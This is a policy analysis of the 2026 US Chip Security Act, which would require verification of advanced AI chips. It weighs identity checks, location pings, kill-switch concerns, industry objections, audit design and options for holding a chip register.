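Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the defense package. Two of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict chipmaking equipment.

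The measures' odds look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. On December 7, Scott said he was confident they could pass that month (EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026)). Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the Blackwell ban, was still urging the Senate to act without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks cited a survey in which 57% of respondents favored limiting chip sales to China, but that is little evidence of public support for tracking.

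If the June text became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report its planned mechanisms to Congress around July 2027, propose rules by September and finalize them by December. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

Some senators have called for more than this. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Scott wants tracking equipment on chips to help identify which companies use them. The June text doesn't require a tag. No ping can identify a chip's user, so Commerce would need audits or the optional register to do that.

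### Identity, location and an off switch

Much of the argument about the act runs together three powers, which would have very different consequences for a chip's owner.

| Power | What the outsider can do | What the owner has to accept | June 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving identity | Learn which chip answered | An occasional check, which an auditor could do on site | Not mentioned |
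| Reporting location | Learn roughly where it answered from | Regular contact with outside servers | One of several options |
| Disabling | Stop the chip from working | A chip that obeys outside commands or needs renewed permission to run | Commerce isn't told to require it |

An H100 can prove its identity without reporting its location, and it can do both without giving anyone a way to switch it off. But a government that wanted to disable only smuggled chips would have to identify them first, so critics have some reason to see chip identity as a first step toward a kill switch. H100s and B200s already have their identity keys, though, and would keep them if the act were rejected. A kill switch would need additional firmware, which Nvidia would have to write and sign.

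The powers also differ in what happens when a check gives a wrong result. Suppose a monthly check wrongly fails one GPU in every 1,000 in a fleet of a million. If the check only reports identity or location, it prompts 1,000 inquiries, many of which will end with someone updating a driver or fixing a firewall. If a failed check automatically disables the GPU, 1,000 working GPUs stop, and training runs that depend on them may stop too.

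The May 2025 bill went partway toward the third power by directing Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, and directing it to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. The June text dropped that study topic and states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

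That wording doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them under other powers, and the text leaves Commerce's other enforcement authority intact. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that gave stronger protection by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Restoring that prohibition would answer the kill-switch objection better than the June wording does.

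Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the current act, plans to go further next year. His bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a GPU could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review. Depending on the design, a GPU might stop working if its license expired or the licensing service failed. Foreign buyers might reasonably worry about this bill even if they consider the current act harmless.

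### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms in its March 2026 *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also joined CCIA and other trade associations in a letter asking Congress to evaluate the proposed technology with industry and NIST before requiring anything.

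Foster, by contrast, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. His recollection is therefore modest evidence that Nvidia could build the feature, and it doesn't show whether a determined smuggler could defeat it.

Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence that chip tracking can work. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track chips for US government audits. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs.) Nvidia probably wouldn't require paying customers to use the software if it didn't work at all. But the service offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and the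 requirement can't cover servers that a neocloud's associates buy under another name.

"Untested" is a fair description of pings as an enforcement tool, since nobody has used them against smugglers on a large scale. But it describes audits poorly, and the June text accepts them as a full alternative. Commerce could largely avoid the feasibility problem by choosing audits, though the law might then add little to the inspections BIS already does.

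The trade groups' request that an evaluation come first also has some merit. The June text partly meets it by giving Commerce 210 days to assess the options, with public consultation, before reporting to Congress. It also calls for Commerce's later reviews to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Such an estimate, if published, would be more useful than either side's current claims.

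### Back doors and the Clipper chip

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for lawful sale in China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that built-in back doors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder.

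Identity checks and pings don't fit the usual meaning of a back door, which is a hidden or special way to get into a system. A GPU that signs a random number gives the verifier a signature, not access to the GPU's data or programs. But a service that answers outside messages gives attackers one more piece of software to probe, and the owner has to let those messages through the firewall. The June text would have Commerce weigh new vulnerabilities when it considers stronger mechanisms.

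Nvidia's distinction has also become harder to maintain. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, four months after Reber's post, customers could choose whether to install the software. Nvidia will now require it of neoclouds abroad as a condition of doing business.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip for telephones. The US government would have held copies of the keys so it could listen to calls when legally authorized. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

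The comparison is weak on access, because a GPU's public key can't unlock anything, but it works better as a warning about evasion. The flaw that researcher Matt Blaze found let users keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from listening, although the Center describes it as allowing unauthorized access through the back door. People could evade the control if they wanted to, while ordinary users would still have had to trust it. Chip verification could fail in the same way if smugglers learned to defeat it.

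Beijing's later protests were broader. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add all three chip bills to the defense bill. China would presumably have objected to the sales ban and the equipment restrictions even without the Chip Security Act. It also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it has a reason to encourage doubts about Nvidia's. The doubts could still be sincere, since no government would want a rival's agency checking on its data centers.

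### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The semiconductor group fears that the act would undermine "global trust" in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but argues that a government mandate for the same check would suggest growing US control over the technology.

Supporters expect a mandate to increase sales rather than reduce them. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders that verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The reasoning is that BIS could approve larger shipments to countries such as Malaysia if it could check on them afterward. Security firms that sell verification technology would gain customers from a mandate,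 and chipmakers would bear much of the cost, so both groups have a financial interest in having their forecasts believed.

The texts offer little in return for cooperation. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for more flexible export rules for chips with verification, but it wouldn't have to recommend any, and BIS wouldn't have to approve licenses faster. A seller who installed the technology in 2027 might wait a long time for the larger shipments.

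Sales to the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia are probably more at stake than sales to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China and tells investors to expect no revenue from there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter. Buyers in those other regions couldn't avoid the law by choosing AMD, because it covers advanced chips from any American designer. They would have to buy foreign chips or accept the checks. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions are met. One of those conditions is that BIS's existing powers haven't dealt with the competition from foreign chips outside the rules.

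Nobody has published good evidence on how many customers would leave, but Nvidia's new requirement could provide some. If neoclouds abroad keep ordering Blackwells at the same rate once they must install Fleet Intelligence, the fear of lost sales will look exaggerated. A drop in orders would be harder to interpret because BIS's November licensing rule began at nearly the same time.

### Periodic audits are easier to prepare for

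FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, endorsed the act as a way to make export controls more effective, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* quotes the House select committee on China calling a smuggling case a "wake-up call". Rehman, who says she has no legal training, supports the act's aim but thinks its description of audits as "periodic" is too weak, because an operator that knows roughly when auditors will come can prepare. The New York case supports her concern, since prosecutors allege that the defendants labeled replica servers before an inspection they knew about.

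If a data center is audited once a year, always in December, a diverter who removes servers in January has 11 safe months. If audits instead come at random, averaging one a year, the chance of an audit is about 8% within any given month and about 39% within six months, so the diverter is never guaranteed a safe period. But there is a 37% chance that a whole year passes without an audit, so it makes sense to combine random visits with scheduled ones, as nuclear inspectors do and Rehman recommends.

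Congress might not have to change the text to allow short-notice visits. "Periodic" doesn't mean "announced", so Commerce could specify such visits in its rules. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS or accredited auditors choose between scheduled and unannounced inspections based on the operator's risk and record. Operators would probably lobby for scheduled inspections.

### Who would hold the register?

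The May 2025 and June 2026 texts would both let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end user. The May bill would have let Commerce demand the data from holders of licenses and other authorizations. The June text would extend that power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Rehman wants a compulsory register because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify an international treaty.

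For a Malaysian owner, a chip register would mean giving a foreign government a list of its computing sites. Part of that list is already in the license applications that BIS now requires for Malaysia, but a register would keep the list up to date and could cover older chips. The US government could use the list in trade disputes or to plan sanctions, as well as to catch smugglers. A thief could use it to find valuable hardware, and a competitor could use it to learn how fast the company is growing.

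The June text offers some protection. It asks Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that require data to stay in the country, and it extends the main export control law's confidentiality provision for companies' information to the new system. But it also extends a provision that largely exempts export control decisions from the usual review by US courts, so an owner would have to persuade Commerce itself to correct a wrong entry in the register.

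Nvidia could hold the register instead. It knows which keys it put in which GPUs, and Fleet Intelligence already sends it data. But it would be reporting on its own customers, and its count of Megaspeed's chips was 50,000 short. A host government such as Malaysia's could compel local companies to register, and those companies might trust it more than they trust Washington. BIS would then depend on that government for honest and prompt answers.

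The data could also be split, with Nvidia keeping the list that links keys to boards and Malaysia keeping the list that links keys to owners. If BIS found a suspicious GPU, it could ask Malaysia about that GPU's key and learn the owner's name without seeing the rest of the list.

Another option would leave each list with the owner. The Malaysian company would write down its 512 public keys and their location, add a long secret random number, and send BIS only a hash of the result. BIS couldn't work out the list from the hash, but the company couldn't change the list later without changing the hash. During an audit, the company would show the full list to an accredited auditor, who would recalculate the hash and test the GPUs. However, BIS could no longer search the lists. Two companies could list the same GPU without BIS noticing, and if a GPU turned up in Shanghai, BIS would have to ask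 one owner after another whether it was theirs.
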